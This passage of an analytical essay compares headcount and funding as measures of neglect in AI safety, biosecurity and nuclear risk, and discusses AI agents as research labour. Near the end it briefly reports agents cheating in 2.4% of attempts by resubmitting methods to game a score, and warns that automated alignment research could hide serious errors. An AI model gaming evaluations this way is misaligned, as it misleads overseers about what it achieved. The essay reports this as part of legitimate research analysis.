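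The right elasticity is uncertain even for AI companies, which have better records than most charities. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that computing and researchers were substitutes in their basic model, but complements when they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. If the two are complements, more of one is of limited use without more of the other. A funder who relied on the first estimate might buy computing to make up for a shortage of researchers, which would be a mistake if the second is correct.

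Thresholds cause a different problem. If a laboratory needs five people to run any experiments, the first four add nothing until the fifth joins. Someone who could lead one of the ten biosecurity projects in need of leaders might put several other people and a few million dollars to work, far more than their 1/160 share of the field's headcount.

### What Forum users would count

In Rockwell's thread on when AI safety would stop being neglected, Eli Rose of Coefficient Giving called dollars "a pretty reasonable place to start". Rose also thought it reasonable to count people, and warned that adjusting for quality might change the results a lot. Starting with dollars works well when people and money grow together, as they roughly did in AI safety between 2022 and 2025, but less well for 2026, when funding is growing much faster than the workforce.

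Carl Shulman put more weight on people. He wanted to see whether media attention would lead to more than "a few hundred people working on the problem as such", and whether governments would give AI safety priority when it conflicted with their other goals. He pointed to COVID-19, which did less to end the neglect of catastrophic pandemics than one might have expected. Congress turned down a prevention plan that Shulman considered pretty good, and engineered pandemics got little more attention than before.

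The biosecurity figures support Shulman's view. American biodefence spending has grown by nearly 60% since 2019, yet only about 160 people work full-time on the worst risks. Mirror bacteria are evidence against that view, because scientists with other jobs made much of the progress. A narrow headcount is a good measure of how many people will keep working on a problem after public interest fades, but it poorly reflects how much everyone else is contributing.

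In a different Forum discussion, a critic of the 80,000 Hours nuclear figure argued that a donor shouldn't add up different types of capital. Governments spend a lot on nuclear risk while civil society has almost no money, so many obvious projects remain undone. The critic also called the 80,000 Hours estimate "entirely made up" and suggested that a similar total for AI could reach billions if it included the cost of regulating technology.

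Another user replied that a problem with plenty of government money should still be less pressing than one with none. The user argued that governments would probably have funded the neglected projects if they were so good, and may have reasons for not funding them that outsiders can't see. The critic answered that the most valuable philanthropic work is often advising or challenging a government, which that government can't fund.

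One can test this disagreement by treating government money, G, and philanthropic money, P, as separate inputs. Suppose c is the weight of philanthropy in the field's output and progress is logarithmic. One more philanthropic dollar then adds c/P. If the two kinds of money were interchangeable, it would add 1/(G+P). The separate count gives the higher value whenever

c > P/(G+P)

With $40 million from philanthropists and the discounted $1 billion from governments, the right-hand side is about 4%. If independent advice and unofficial diplomacy account for 10% of what the field achieves, a donor's dollar does 2.6 times as much as you would estimate from the combined total. The 10% figure seems plausible for nuclear risk, where private groups can hold talks with rival states that officials can't, so the critic has the better case. But the $1 billion still matters, because a donor who mainly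 pays for things that governments already buy gets no such advantage.

Counting only grants doesn't remove the problem either. One participant found that the largest grant under "nuclear issues" in an index of peace and security funding came from a former US government funder and paid to store spent reactor fuel in Maryland, which does little to prevent a nuclear war.

A fourth commenter, in Rockwell's thread, would stop using neglectedness for AI safety, because a field can become less neglected and more tractable at the same time. The two-input model shows how this could happen. Suppose other inputs triple in 2026, in line with funding, and the workforce grows by half. With a = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.1. An additional person then adds about 41% more progress than a year earlier if progress is proportional to output, but a third less if progress is logarithmic.

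The commenter is right that a larger field can be a better place to work. That is a good reason to ignore small changes in a field's size, or to ignore size altogether when choosing between two specific jobs. But a sevenfold difference in size is still informative to someone choosing between whole fields without estimates of what particular projects would achieve.

### Which fields lack people, and which lack money

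The two counts are more informative together. Dividing private money by people outside government gives a rough idea of how well funded each person is:

| Field | Private money per person | Main shortage reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | $580,000–660,000 | Experienced researchers, managers and grantmakers |
| Catastrophic biological risk, 2026 | Over $625,000 | People, especially project leaders and mentors |
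| Nuclear risk, early to mid-2020s | $63,000–95,000 | Money |

The AI figure leaves out people at AI companies and in government. The nuclear figure divides recent funding by a rough headcount for 2021, and universities pay some of those people. Even so, the nuclear figure is far lower than the others and wouldn't cover the full cost of a policy specialist in Washington. Funding per person matches what people in the three fields say they are short of, which neither count would show alone. AI safety has the largest headcount and biosecurity may have the smallest, yet both need people.

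A shortage can also change much faster than a headcount. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarises more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, from around the end of February 2024. Donors then had less money than before, and there were many more opportunities in AI safety, so extra funding seemed unusually valuable. Many junior people had just entered the field, and the post suggested that mentoring and management were the biggest bottleneck.

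Two years later the money had arrived, but much of it could take years to spend because too few people can find and assess projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member expects dozens of other donors the organization advises to add to its own AI grants of about $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving is recruiting grantmakers and is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so neither source is neutral, but the staffing figures support them. In an earlier 2026 edition of its bulletin, Manifund listed 70 full-time equivalents working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Expected grants come to about $14 million per person at Coefficient Giving and $125 million per person at the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging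 about $1.8 million. To give away $1 billion, the same 70 people would have to make two and a half times as many grants, or grants two and a half times as large.

The shortage of mentors has lasted longer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, concludes that the field has strong programmes for young technical researchers but too few senior researchers to guide them, and that the route into policy work is less well developed. Money is also scarce in parts of AI safety. One Forum writer says research charities have plenty of it while political advocacy groups are still very short.

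In biosecurity, *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says, "The primary constraint at the moment is people." Its author works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, and wrote the post to attract recruits, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. But the author has also helped launch research programmes with mentors, and reports that a shortage of mentors is the main limit on every such programme. Even 20 to 30 minutes of a mentor's time a week could decide whether someone changes career. A commenter who works on biosecurity policy agreed, expecting to achieve more by helping newcomers than through their own research.

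Nuclear risk has the opposite problem, as the new consortium's 12 grants from nearly 500 applications suggest. Coefficient Giving doesn't fill the gap partly because its staff have limited time and can move more money by making large grants in areas they already cover, according to the write-up of the 2024 conversations. A shortage of grantmakers in one field can therefore keep money out of another. The same write-up suggested that nuclear security would suit medium-sized donors willing to specialise.

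### What to count before deciding

For a job seeker, the number of people who could do the same job is more useful than the total headcount, which hides large differences in skill. If a field has 900 junior researchers and 100 senior ones, and the two groups matter equally to its output, one more senior researcher adds nine times as much as one more junior. A recent graduate and an experienced laboratory head should therefore draw different conclusions from the AI safety headcount of 1,100. Both would also need to know whether there is money to pay them. A small headcount in nuclear policy is less encouraging if the organisations there can't afford to hire.

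For a donor, the useful dollar total is the money available from all sources for the kind of work they are considering. It might show that AI safety research is well funded and AI policy advocacy is not, which a total for the whole field would hide. The donor also needs to know whether the grantee can find staff. In biosecurity, a grant that persuades an experienced manager to start a new organisation may do much more than an equally large grant to a team that has had two vacancies for a year. A donor with little time can also fund more grantmakers to make these judgements.

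Governments have more options than either because they can reassign adjacent specialists as well as hire new people, so they need a broader count. Moving 1% of the 20,000 to 50,000 people in American federal biodefence onto the worst biological risks would supply 200 to 500 workers, more than the 160 specialists in the narrow count. A government that used only the narrow count would overlook reassignment, its cheapest way to expand the field.

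It should also keep a separate count of posts that need rare experience. Losing the State Department's arms control experts would barely change the dollar total for nuclear risk, but a list of people who had negotiated or verified a treaty would show the loss immediately. Spending totals are more useful to governments for work that is mostly purchasing, such as stockpiling respirators.

### AI agents as research labour

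The two-input model treats people and money as separate, but AI agents can now do some of a researcher's work for a fee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August the median researcher at the company used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. In October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

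Agent use of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, about the full cash cost of an alignment researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI itself spends less than that on the use, because list prices are what outside customers pay and presumably include a profit. But if its 200 or so safety staff used agents at the median rate, their use would be worth $120 million a year at list prices. Including that amount would raise the dollar total for AI safety by about three times what philanthropists give to nuclear risk, without changing the headcount.

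It is harder to tell how much work the agents replace. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity and is a poor guide to quality. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

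OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about their own teams. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this answer means that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, so each person gets about two thirds more done. A headcount would not capture this gain. However, the question was hypothetical, and no team had to work with fewer people.

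For safety research, the best evidence of substitution comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce a specific fault in a small AI model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven faults the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

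Each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour, so for this kind of task a dollar of AI fees buys more than 37 times as much working time as a dollar of human pay. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in fees, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also needed specialised chips to train the models.

The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, while the humans submitted a single proposal. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no detectable benefit, so people may still be needed to decide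 what to measure, but not to suggest how to improve the score. The agents also need some supervision, since they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

AI agents perform much less well when there is no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have been only slightly better than chance.

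Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement by letting them discuss their differences and keeping only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly and saw a large difference. Experts judge fairly clear cases better than current models do, but on an ordinary pair of proposals a second expert may not be much help either.

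Poor judgement matters more when agents produce a lot of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the problem was solved. In that case, more research output would make things worse, which can't happen in the two-input model.

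If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the whole field. OpenAI expects the least automatable work to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to become the main bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that extra computing for AI agents adds less to research when computing grows much faster than the human workforce.

Suppose a fifth of a technical researcher's work needs a person, and agents can do the rest almost instantly. Each researcher could then get up to five times as much done. Perhaps nine tenths of a nuclear diplomat's work needs a person, so a diplomat could get at most 11% more done. Headcounts would not reflect this difference, even though one field had gained the equivalent of several times its workforce. Headcount would also be a poor way to compare AI safety in 2026 with AI safety in 2022.

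A headcount still predicts what one more person would add within one field at one time. If every researcher in a field of 1,100 has the same access to agents, one more researcher makes the field about 0.1% larger, provided that person can do the work that agents can't. In AI safety, that work is increasingly choosing problems, designing tests and deciding which results to trust. People who mainly carry out well-defined experiments compete with agents that cost $4 an hour, so counting them together with research leaders will overstate how many people do the work that agents can't.

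An analyst could instead count the agents as workers, but running time is a bad substitute for full-time equivalents. At 5.7 agent workdays per person, agents would add 1,140 workers to OpenAI's 200 safety staff, more than McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025.
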